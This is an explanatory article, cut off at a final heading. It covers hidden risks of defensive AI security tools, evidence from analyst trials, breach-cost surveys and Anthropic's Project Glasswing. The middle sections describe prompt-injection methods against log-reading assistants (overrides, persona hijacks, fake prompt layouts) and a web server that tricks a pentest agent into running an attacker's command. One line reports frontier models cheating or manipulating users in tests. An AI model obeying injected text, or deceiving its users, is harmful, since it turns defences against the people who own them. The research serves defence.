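# Hidden dependencies created by deploying AI systems as defensive tools

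## Why a defensive AI tool can add risk as well as remove it

A defensive AI tool is an AI system that protects computer systems, for example by watching networks for intruders, sorting security alerts, reviewing code, searching software for flaws or writing fixes. Spam filters and antivirus products have long used machine learning (software that picks up patterns from examples). Newer tools use large language models, which can read and explain logs and source code and, when connected to other software, act on what they read. A model that works through a series of such actions toward a goal is called an agent.

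Governments are pressing organisations to adopt these tools. In a joint statement, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) (of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote that organisations with AI in their security operations can detect vulnerabilities earlier, improve their software, monitor unusual behaviour and respond faster. They also wrote that resilience "cannot depend on a single solution or technology".

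An organisation can easily follow the first piece of advice in a way that breaks the second. For example, it buys an AI tool, finds that the tool does the work of several analysts, and lets the analysts go. Its security then depends on the tool, the company that sells it, the underlying model and the data that the model reads. Quite possibly nobody recorded these dependencies at the time of purchase. A hidden dependency is something a defence needs in order to work that the organisation did not account for when it adopted the defence.

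### What the tools read and what they can do

How much harm a tool can do depends largely on its privileges, meaning what it is allowed to read, change or run. These privileges differ a good deal between the main kinds of defensive tool.

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic, log-in records and program activity for behaviour that matches a known attack or is unusual for that user or machine. The simplest detectors only raise alerts, so they need read access to nearly everything but no permission to make changes. Someone must then triage the alerts, sorting them by whether they are real and how urgent they are. A large organisation can receive thousands of alerts a day, more than its analysts can investigate. A triage tool ranks them using context such as who owns the machine and what else happened that hour. It also needs no permission to make changes, but analysts may never open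 an alert it marks as noise, so a wrong ranking can hide an attack as effectively as a missed detection can.

Code review tools read proposed changes to a program before developers accept them, and either comment on the change or block it. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre suggests, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, that defenders use AI to check their own code before they deploy it. Flaw-finding tools also examine code already in use, often by running it with unusual inputs to see what breaks. Their output is sensitive because a list of unfixed weaknesses is as useful to an attacker as to the owner. Automated repair tools need the most privilege because they must write to the code, run tests and, where no person approves the fix, ship it to users.

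Detection and triage tools are also gaining the power to act. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists automated lockdown among the defensive uses of AI. It also describes security teams experimenting with several agents that work together to identify attacks, act against them and check one another's work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* includes automated mitigation and response alongside detection and system hardening.

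### Why planners call adoption low-regret

A low-regret measure is an action that works nearly as well as the best available option in every future under consideration. Planners look for such measures when they cannot predict which future they will get. Cyber security planners are in that position in 2026, because nobody knows how fast attackers will take up AI, or whether a given hospital should worry more about a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service.

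The case for AI defences is that they help almost regardless of who the attacker is. A tool that finds and fixes a software flaw before anyone exploits it protects against every attacker who might have used it, and a tool that helps an analyst find the one real alert sooner is just as broadly useful. Futurescot reported that the UK's NCSC named hostile states and organised crime together as the threats when it set out a plan to use frontier AI (the most capable models) for national cyber defence.

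*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, expects AI to help unskilled attackers write malware and break into networks, and to let skilled ones run swarms of agents against many targets at once. To counter both, it recommends using the best models to find and patch flaws now, then using AI-enabled defences to keep watching for new ones.

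Going without AI defences also looks risky. According to the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), organisations without them would leave critical infrastructure exposed to autonomous attacks on a scale that human defenders cannot handle. Even if such attacks never become common, the tools are still useful against ordinary crime. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that Bernardi and colleagues recommended "AI-enhanced cyber defence" in 2024 as a way for societies to adapt to advanced AI.

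The evidence for the gains is weaker than the urgency of the advice suggests. CSIS concedes that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the balance between offensive and defensive AI remains uncertain, and current efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested.

A more basic gap in the low-regret argument is that it considers futures with different attackers but assumes the tool works in all of them. If we include futures in which the tool fails or works for somebody else, adoption may no longer be low-regret.

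### Four routes from dependence to loss

An organization that depends on a defensive AI tool can suffer losses in four ways: an attacker feeds the tool hostile input, the tool's supplier is compromised, the organization loses access to the tool, or the tool itself takes a wrong action.

An AI defensive tool usually adds to a system's attack surface, which is all the points at which an outsider can send input to the system or otherwise affect it. No defensive tool can avoid hostile input, because it has to read what attackers send in order to detect attacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the older form of this problem in a report on machine learning. A detector relies on patterns in data, so attackers can manipulate those patterns to evade it, and the techniques that make a detector harder to fool often make it less accurate.

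Language models add a further weakness because they receive both instructions and data as text and do not reliably distinguish between them. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads as data, and the model follows them. A bug report might contain an instruction to close every related report, which the triage tool would then carry out. CSIS lists injected prompts among the attacks already seen in practice, and warns that they can extract confidential information or even turn a defence against its owner. It also lists poisoned data, where an adversary subtly alters the inputs so that the defender's algorithm gives wrong answers.

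Attackers can also target the company that makes the tool, compromising its product to reach its customers. This is called a supply-chain attack. Security products are attractive targets because customers install them on nearly every machine and give them high privileges. AI adds the data and machine-learning infrastructure behind the model to the supply chain, as Megas and colleagues point out. A supplier can also do similar damage by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.

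When many organisations rely on the same few providers, one such event can reach all of them. This concentration risk can lead to correlated failure, in which many users or layers of defence fail together from a shared cause. Correlated failure can also happen inside a single organisation. In *The AI cyber security challenge*, MacInnes quotes Peter Watson of the consultancy Leading Resolutions on customers who buy log analysis, device protection and identity management from one vendor. Watson thinks the "blast radius" of a compromise at that vendor, or even of a licensing dispute, becomes enormous.

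Sean Remnant of Ignition Technology, a security distributor, disagrees in the same article. He thinks the gaps between many disconnected products are the greater danger, and that customers consolidate deliberately because the benefits are worth it. Both men work in the industry, and both may be right, because a single platform could well make ordinary breaches less common while making the rare bad one much worse.

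A defensive tool can also become unavailable. Many such tools rely on a model that runs on its provider's servers, and customers can use it only on the provider's terms. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece by a director at the software-support firm Origina, distinguishes security, which keeps attackers out, from resilience, which keeps a business running when a system is unavailable for any reason. A policy decision on the other side of the world can have the same operational effect as a hack. The article's example is Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which customers lost almost overnight and later regained.

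Other organisations never had access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI offered their strongest cyber models only to selected governments, institutions and vetted defenders. An open-weight model avoids this problem because its developer publishes the trained parameters. An organisation can download them and use the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot switch it off, but the organisation must then run, secure and update the model itself.

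A defensive AI tool can cause harm without any outsider's involvement. Jonathan Wright of Global Cloud Exchange, a network company, told MacInnes that agents can isolate infected parts of a network and replace log-in credentials within milliseconds, with people overseeing the response instead of carrying it out. An agent that has misread the situation acts just as fast. It could cut off a healthy server, or lock a payroll system and leave it as unusable as if a criminal had locked it. Richard Ford of the security firm Integrity360 told MacInnes that a company that does not fully understand what its AI systems can access is "introducing risk at speed".

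Some of these errors may come from a model cheating or manipulating its users, not just misreading something. CSIS notes that frontier models have done both in tests, that nobody knows how often this happens elsewhere, and that experts cannot yet prevent it completely. Megas and colleagues propose human checks, along with confidence thresholds that indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on. These are sensible, but each human check reduces the speed that was the reason for buying the tool.

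### Regret in a worked example

In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of the chosen option and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances. If a firm loses 16 and could have lost 9 by choosing differently, its regret is 7. One way to choose under uncertainty is to find each option's largest regret across all possible futures and pick the option with the smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule, called minimax regret, in 1951. It can be used without probabilities, which is helpful when there are no good estimates of them.

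The following figures are invented for illustration. They represent an organisation's total losses over some period, including spending on defence, in arbitrary units.

An organisation with no AI loses 10 in every case, because the fate of a tool it does not own makes no difference. An organisation that buys one AI tool and cuts its staff loses only 4 while the tool works. It loses 16 if the tool is unavailable during an attack, since too few people remain who know how to respond, and 25 if an attacker compromises the tool. The third organisation buys the tool and keeps a tested fallback: people who still practise the manual procedures, and a second means of detecting and containing an attack. That costs it a little more in good times, but it loses much less in bad ones. (Its loss of 9 during an outage is slightly better than having no AI, on the assumption that flaws the tool has already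 fixed stay fixed.)

| Option | Tool works | Tool unavailable during an attack | Tool compromised | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 (regret 6) | 10 (regret 1) | 10 (regret 0) | 6 |
| One AI tool, staff cut | 4 (regret 0) | 16 (regret 7) | 25 (regret 15) | 15 |
| AI tool plus tested fallback | 5 (regret 1) | 9 (regret 0) | 12 (regret 2) | 2 |

By this measure, the organisation that cut its staff made the worst of the three choices, worse than ignoring AI. Only using the tool with a fallback is low-regret as planners use the term.

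Cutting the staff can still give the lowest average loss. Suppose the tool has a 90% chance of working, an 8% chance of being unavailable and a 2% chance of being compromised. The expected loss is then 0.90 × 4 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.02 × 25 = 5.38 with the staff cut, 5.46 with the fallback and 10 with no AI. A manager who looks only at the average would therefore cut the staff, although this reduces the expected loss by only 0.08 units compared with keeping the fallback.

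A slightly higher chance of failure would reverse that lead. The fallback adds 1 unit of loss when the tool works, but reduces the loss by 7 when the tool is unavailable and by 13 when it is compromised. If outages stay four times as likely as compromises, the average reduction in a failure is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 13 = 8.2. The fallback therefore has the lower expected loss once the probability of failure, multiplied by 8.2, exceeds the probability that the tool works. That happens above 1 ÷ 9.2, or about 11%, compared with 10% in the example. Above about 43%, even having no AI has a lower expected loss than the tool with the staff cut.

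A vendor's uptime record is weak evidence of whether a customer's probability of failure is above or below 11%, because the relevant probability is the chance that the tool fails during an attack. An attacker who knows which tool the target relies on has a strong reason to disable or mislead it first. Correlated failure makes recovery harder, since outside experts are difficult to hire when all their other clients have lost the same tool.

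The example also shows why a claimed benefit can mislead. The net security gain of a defence is the losses it prevents minus the losses and costs it adds. Compared with no AI, the tool with the staff cut has a net gain of 6 when it works and net losses of 6 and 15 in the two cases where it does not. With the fallback, it has a net gain of 5 when it works, and a gain of 1 and a loss of 2 in the other two cases. A pilot study run only while the tool works would measure only the gains of 6 and 5, so cutting the staff would look better.

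"Adopt AI" therefore covers at least two options, and whether adoption is low-regret depends on what the organisation keeps alongside the tool. Watson, in MacInnes, describes the losing side as "whoever automates their way out of understanding what they're actually protecting", which fits the middle row of the table.

Megas and colleagues come close to recommending what the bottom row describes. They advise organisations to identify which of their defences rely on AI, tell the relevant teams and establish backup plans. However, they propose only moderate priority for this item when AI is used for defence, but high priority for AI systems in general. This seems backwards, because attackers have more reason to disable a defence than a demand forecast. The ranking may still change, because NIST was reviewing more than 1,400 comments on the draft in spring 2026, according to its *Discussion Essay*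 (2026).

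## AI assistants for security analysts: measured gains and attempts to mislead them

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack. Its analysts are among the first staff whose work the organisation can hand to a defensive AI tool. They work from logs, which are computer records of events such as log-ins and web requests. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects the logs in a central database.

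According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which introduces a test for AI triage systems, analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Most alerts stop at the first stage of triage, where someone either closes them or passes them to a more senior colleague.

### How an assistant handles an alert

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 and sorts methods for automating alert handling into four stages: filtering out noise, ranking the remaining alerts, linking related alerts, and using generative AI to add context for the analyst.

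In an assistant based on a language model, software usually retrieves a batch of alerts and log entries from the SIEM and puts them as text into a prompt with the developer's instructions. The model then classifies each event as malicious or harmless, writes a summary of the incident, or recommends a response, such as blocking an address. The analyst reads the output and decides what to do. Newer agents also gather evidence. In the test from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, each system starts with a single alert and must search a live SIEM before it reaches a decision.

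Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that half of the breached organisations in an annual IBM survey had deployed AI agents in their security operations centres, mostly for threat hunting (searching for intruders that alerts have missed) and automated response and containment. Individual analysts may be more cautious. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage, cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that analysts use language models mainly to understand material and seldom to make triage decisions.

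### Trials with analysts

The best evidence of gains comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups should not differ systematically in any other way. Microsoft ran the main trials, and it sells the products it tested.

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials of Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for analysts. The first, in October 2023, had 149 participants with no particular security training. The second, from December 2023 to January 2024, had 147 security professionals. Participants logged in to a test version of Microsoft's security console that contained two staged attacks, one using ransomware and one using email fraud. Half of them had Copilot. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right response,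 and wrote a summary of the incident.

| Effect of having Copilot | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the questions | 35% higher | 7% higher |
| Time needed for equal accuracy, all tasks | 26% less | 23% less |
| Time needed for equal accuracy, response task | 19% less (not statistically significant) | 26% more |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15 | 10.6, against 5.9 without | 7.0, against 4.7 without |

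The professionals gained speed but little accuracy, which makes sense because they had less to learn from the tool. They were slower on the response task, however, and Edelman and colleagues think this is because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

The summary scores deserve some caution. A language model graded the summaries and was not instructed to check for unsupported claims, so a summary containing false statements could still score well. Participants could also paste in Copilot's text. Even without Copilot, the novices included more of the key facts than the professionals did, so the count probably reflects how much people chose to write as well as how much they understood.

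The trials may also overstate Copilot's benefits because the tasks closely matched its features, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, and the professionals had to work without their usual software. Participants' own impressions were even less reliable. Novices with Copilot believed that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about 5 minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up. An organisation that asks its staff how much time a tool saves could therefore greatly overestimate the savings.

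A later Microsoft trial studied IT administrators, who manage accounts and devices. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports that administrators using Security Copilot were about 35% more accurate and took about 30% less time. All of these trials used AI models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

A more recent trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), examined an agent that does part of the triage itself. In it, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order with no AI help. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasoning for each email, with the emails it considered malicious first. The remaining 59 had the same order but did not know that an AI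 had arranged it, which let Bono separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original pool correctly, so Bono gave some emails a false verdict, with a plausible explanation, to see how analysts would react.

In the headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in the original pool. If 20% are malicious and the agent is right less often, the improvement falls to 3.1 times.

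Both figures also depend on the analysts working as the product intends. The agent closes every email it judges harmless, which is most of them, and the analysts see only the rest. Bono estimates that this shorter queue accounts for about 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations for the other 17%.

The effect on protection is less clear. Analysts with a perfect agent caught 88% of malicious emails, compared with 79% in the control group. Those whose agent recognised only 80% of malicious emails, close to the rate Microsoft measures internally, caught 70%. The shortfall relative to the control group was not statistically significant after adjustment for the analysts' experience, so the trial cannot show whether an imperfect agent leaves protection unchanged or makes it somewhat worse.

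Independent trials with working analysts are hard to find. In October 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* still described the use of language-model agents for efficient and reliable first-stage triage as "largely underexplored". AI triage has had successes outside trials. In July 2026, for example, it detected a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but a single success does not show how many attacks a tool misses.

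### What breach-cost surveys can show

Security teams that need to justify a purchase often cite figures on the cost of breaches. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, a breach cost organisations $4.99 million on average, and those that used AI and automation extensively in security paid $1.93 million less than those that used none. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* adds that the extensive users identified and contained breaches 65 days faster.

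The figures come from 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored it and analysed the results, according to IBM's (2026) press release. IBM sells security products.

IBM writes that AI and automation are "delivering an average savings of USD 1.93 million per breach". SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) goes further and presents the figure as a return on investment to weigh against the price of tools and staff. Both treat a difference between two groups of organisations as if AI had caused it. Organisations that buy a lot of security AI probably also have bigger budgets, more staff and better backups, and any of these could make a breach cheaper.

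The previous year's survey shows how misleading this reading can be. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), organisations with extensive security AI had breach costs $1.90 million lower than organisations with none. The report contains similar gaps for other factors:

- $1.13 million for building security into software development
- $0.92 million for using a SIEM and security analytics
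- $1.57 million for having little or no shortage of security skills

These gaps must overlap, and the survey cannot show how much of the saving is due to AI. If each gap were a separate saving, an organisation that went from none of these four advantages to all of them would save $5.52 million per breach. That is the average cost of a breach at an organisation without security AI, so its breaches would cost nothing.

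IBM acknowledges many of these limits in its 2025 report. It warns that the sampling was not scientific, that margins of error cannot be calculated from the data, and that omitted variables might explain the results. It also says the sample probably leans toward organisations with mature security programmes.

The survey covers only organisations that suffered a breach, so it cannot show whether AI prevents breaches. This could hide a benefit. If AI tools stop the easy attacks, the remaining breaches at organisations with those tools will tend to be harder to stop and more expensive. But the cost of a breach does not include the price of the tools, so even a real saving of $1.93 million would not be a net gain.

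Changes over time also don't show whether security AI lowers the cost of breaches. The share of organisations without it fell from 28% in the 2025 report to about a quarter in 2026, while the average cost of a breach rose by 12%. The average time to identify and contain a breach rose to 247 days, the first increase in five years, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). If wider use of AI reliably lowered costs, we might have expected them to fall. But attackers also used more AI, so the increase is not evidence that the defences failed.

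### From evading a detector to instructing it

Neither the trials nor the surveys measured what happens when an attacker tries to mislead the tool. Researchers were misleading machine-learning products well before language models became common. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed how to get past Cylance's antivirus software, which relied on a trained model to recognise malicious files. The firm's researchers studied how the software scored files and found that it strongly favoured those resembling a particular video game. When they added text from the game to malicious files, the software rated most of them as safe, though the files still worked. Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, released a fix.

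The Skylight researchers first had to work out what the model had learned. An attacker can write instructions to a language model in plain English, which can make it easier to mislead. In a security operations centre, the logs already provide a way to deliver those instructions. Many log fields contain text chosen by the sender of a request, including the web address requested, the user name tried at log-in and the browser's description of itself. The organisation records this text automatically, and its AI assistant later reads it.

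Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how well such attacks work. They assumed an attacker with no password and no access to the internal network, who knows that a language model will read the logs but does not know its exact instructions. They compared four kinds of injected text:

- a direct override, which tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions
- a persona hijack, which claims to come from someone with authority, such as a security manager
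- context manipulation, which imitates the layout of the prompt so that the log appears to end and a finished verdict appears to follow
- an obfuscated payload, which makes an instruction look like encoded data

The model's task was to classify a log entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang compared four ways of setting up the assistant. The simplest put the log text into the prompt with no protection. The second wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed phrases typical of injected instructions. The fourth used the tags without the filter and restricted the output to a fixed set of labels or prewritten sentences.

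For each of the 48 combinations, the researchers generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, and added an injection to every malicious entry. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They counted an injection as successful if the model called a malicious entry harmless, advised against acting on it, or wrote a summary that omitted or downplayed the attack.

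The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best in each case.

| Task | No protection | Fields tagged as untrusted | Tags and phrase filter | Tags and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

With 120 malicious entries per combination, differences of less than about 7 to 9 percentage points could be due to chance. Direct overrides never worked for classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Obfuscated payloads failed every time, which suggests that the model rarely missed these attacks on its own, so the injections probably caused the high success rates elsewhere.

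Across all the attacks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages understate the risk because they include two methods that an informed attacker would not bother with. For persona hijacks and context manipulation alone, the average fell from about 50% to just under 24%.

A defence that helps with one task may do less well on another. When the model was forced to choose from fixed labels, persona hijacks succeeded 33% of the time in classification, compared with 15% for tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restriction comes too late, because the model has already read the false claim of authority when it chooses a label.

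The model was easiest to mislead when it wrote summaries. With no protection, context manipulation succeeded 96% of the time, yet the model never explicitly labelled the attack as harmless. It omitted the attack, softened its description or concluded that no action was necessary. Software that only checked for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. This is worrying if analysts mainly use language models to understand material, as Singh and colleagues found, because they would ask for summaries.

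The rates apply to single log entries, and most intrusions leave more than one. If an attack creates five entries and the model classifies each separately, with an independent 68% chance of being fooled, the chance that it misses all five is about 15% (0.68⁵). Having the model summarize the whole batch could be more dangerous, because the attacker would have to mislead it only once. The experiment processed entries one at a time, so it did not measure this.

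These numbers also don't measure the failure rates of Security Copilot or any other product. A vendor may use a larger model trained specifically to resist injected instructions, and may add other checks. Real logs also differ from artificial ones because the logging software may cut off or reformat a field, which could break an injection or, less often, help it. And the simulated attackers did not observe the results and try again, as real ones might.

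Such figures can quickly go out of date. In the same study, Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulation of an AI analyst, based on earlier research, which predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time against an unprotected classifier. The rate with gpt-4o-mini was zero. Newer models may also have become resistant to persona hijacks, but a buyer would need test results for the actual product to know.

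There is little field evidence of how often attackers target AI security assistants. According to Help Net Security, about one in five organisations in IBM's 2026 survey reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, and prompt injection was among the costliest types. However, these figures cover AI systems of every kind and do not isolate attacks on security assistants.

### Stronger defences and more powerful agents

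The four set-ups in *Poisoning the Watchtower* leave the model unchanged. In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) instead retrain a model, starting from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. Their principles are specific to security work. For example, the model must not carry out commands it finds in the material under analysis, and must keep the analyst's instructions separate from that material.

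Training uses pairs of responses and teaches the model to prefer the one that follows the principles over the one that violates them. Testers then keep looking for attacks that still work, and the system turns their findings into new or revised principles. Ali and colleagues report that this reduced the attack success rate by 94.7% compared with baseline models, while accuracy on ordinary security tasks remained at 95.1%.

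Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time after training, which implies a rate of roughly 81% before it. That is a large improvement if it holds up outside the developers' own tests, but it may not be enough against an attacker who can easily try many times. If each attempt had an independent 4.3% chance of success, there would be about an even chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, however, and each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice the attacker.

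A successful injection does more damage when the model can act. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the assistant could only give bad advice. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) tested agents that try to break into computer systems to find weaknesses and can run commands on their operator's machine. The agents belonged to a framework maintained by Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works.

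In these tests, an agent examined a hostile web server set up by the researchers. The server first gave an ordinary response. When the agent asked for the full page, the server returned text that presented a harmful command as evidence of a vulnerability. The agent decoded the command and prepared to run it. This took less than 20 seconds. The researchers intercepted the command, which would have given the attacker control of the operator's machine.

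Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack, and all of them succeeded at first, even though the framework already had some protections. One protection labelled web content as data that the agent should not obey. They think the model took the label as a sign that the content was trustworthy, so the safeguard may have helped the attack.

They then added four layers of defence and report that no attack succeeded afterwards, with less than 12 milliseconds of delay and false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of cases. This is encouraging, but they tested their own defence on their own product, and an attacker who knows how the new layers work might find a fifteenth variant that gets past them. The researchers compare prompt injection to cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets attackers plant code in web pages and that has troubled developers for decades. Code-review agents, which also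 read text from strangers, have proved vulnerable to similar takeovers.

### Whether analysts catch the mistakes

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a person review the model's output before anyone dismisses a serious alert. That works only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong. Bono measured this directly by planting errors, and the results are mixed.

When the agent wrongly labeled an email malicious, analysts who saw its verdict accepted the error 54% of the time. The control group, which saw no verdicts, made the same mistake on 48% of those emails, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the agent wrongly labeled malicious emails harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group. Analysts were too trusting mainly when the agent labeled an email harmless, which is the kind of error an attacker wants to cause.

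Bono's data suggest that showing analysts the emails the agent considers harmless is more useful than he concludes. He sees little benefit because analysts will probably agree with the agent anyway. But if an agent recognises 80 of 100 malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, they catch about 70. Nobody catches the other 20 if the agent closes them automatically. If analysts read those too, they find 54% of them even while trusting the agent too much, which adds about 11 and brings the total to about 81.

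If about 12% of reported emails are malicious, analysts would have to look through more than 700 harmless messages to find those 11. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one successful phishing email can do. A less time-consuming compromise might be to have analysts check a random sample of the closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict, since the control group missed far fewer malicious ones. This would also warn the organisation early if attackers learned how to get their emails closed.

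Practitioners seem aware of the problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied people who work in security operations. Participants ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucinations, or information the model invents. According to the study, this is because an analyst can review and discard a false alarm, while a missed attack does far more harm. Participants also noted that an assistant built into their workflow becomes a highly privileged target for attackers. Earlier studies had found that worries about reliability kept adoption low, but many of these participants were willing to adopt the tools anyway because of competitive pressure.

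In the longer term, analysts may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that the first people to supervise an automated system usually learned their skills by doing the job manually, but later generations will not have had that practice. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies her argument to cybersecurity, where the professional body ISC2 estimates a worldwide shortage of 4.7 million experts. If AI is used to fill that gap and takes over routine work such as log analysis, fewer beginners may become the experts who can step in when it is wrong.

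*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill. It also cites findings that experts rely on AI too much, especially when a task is slightly outside their speciality. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to security analysts, since much of the evidence comes from other work, such as medicine, programming and essay writing.

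Novices in Microsoft's trials did much better with Copilot, but the researchers measured their performance only while they had it, so the trials do not show whether they learned anything. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while researchers vary the explanations and confidence levels it provides. That would measure over-reliance. To measure loss of skill, researchers would also have to take the tool away after several months, roughly as an outage would, and test the analysts again.

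## Project Glasswing: finding vulnerabilities faster than they are fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search software for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit). *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the first members. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, another member, which supports open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, plus $4 million for groups that help open-source maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, often as volunteers.

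Anthropic kept the model from the public because it could find flaws for attackers as easily as for defenders, and no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. About 50 organisations had access at first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the programme in June to about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare providers. Members searched their own code, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects.

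A tool that finds flaws in open-source software sends its findings to outside maintainers, who may have no time to deal with them. The protection it offers therefore depends on people the tool's owner does not employ, whereas an alert assistant's output goes to an analyst in the same organisation.

### From a possible flaw to an installed fix

Anthropic uses the term "candidate" for each possible flaw its models report. A candidate may be a crash or only a theory about how an attack could work. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers. Some candidates skip this check and go straight to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers asked for everything.

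The maintainers then decide whether they agree. If they do, they write a fix (a patch) and release a new version. They may also publish an advisory, often with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. The flaw can still be exploited on every machine whose owner has not installed the new version. For this reason, SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that the number of flaws found is not an outcome in itself.

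Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It worked out how an attacker could forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have fixed the library, but the fix protects a device only after its manufacturer or owner updates it.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. This gives users time to update before attackers can read about the flaw.

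### The counts in May and November

The table follows the open-source findings through these stages. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
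| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone directly to maintainers without an outside check. The other 1,862 had come through the security firms, which had confirmed 6,009 flaws. Some of the confirmed flaws that had not been reported are duplicates or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic writes that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

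*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the model rated 6,202 of its open-source candidates as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, confirmed 1,587 as real and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. About three in ten of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, and 75 of those had patches.

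The programme's members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software by then. The update has no comparable breakdown of how many of these flaws members had confirmed or fixed.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing this work were already overloaded. The first reason largely no longer applied by November, when maintainers had had the May reports for more than five months. The 629 patches could cover at most about two-fifths of those reports, although some of the rest may have been duplicates or mistakes.

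According to the May update, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

### Mozilla and Cloudflare

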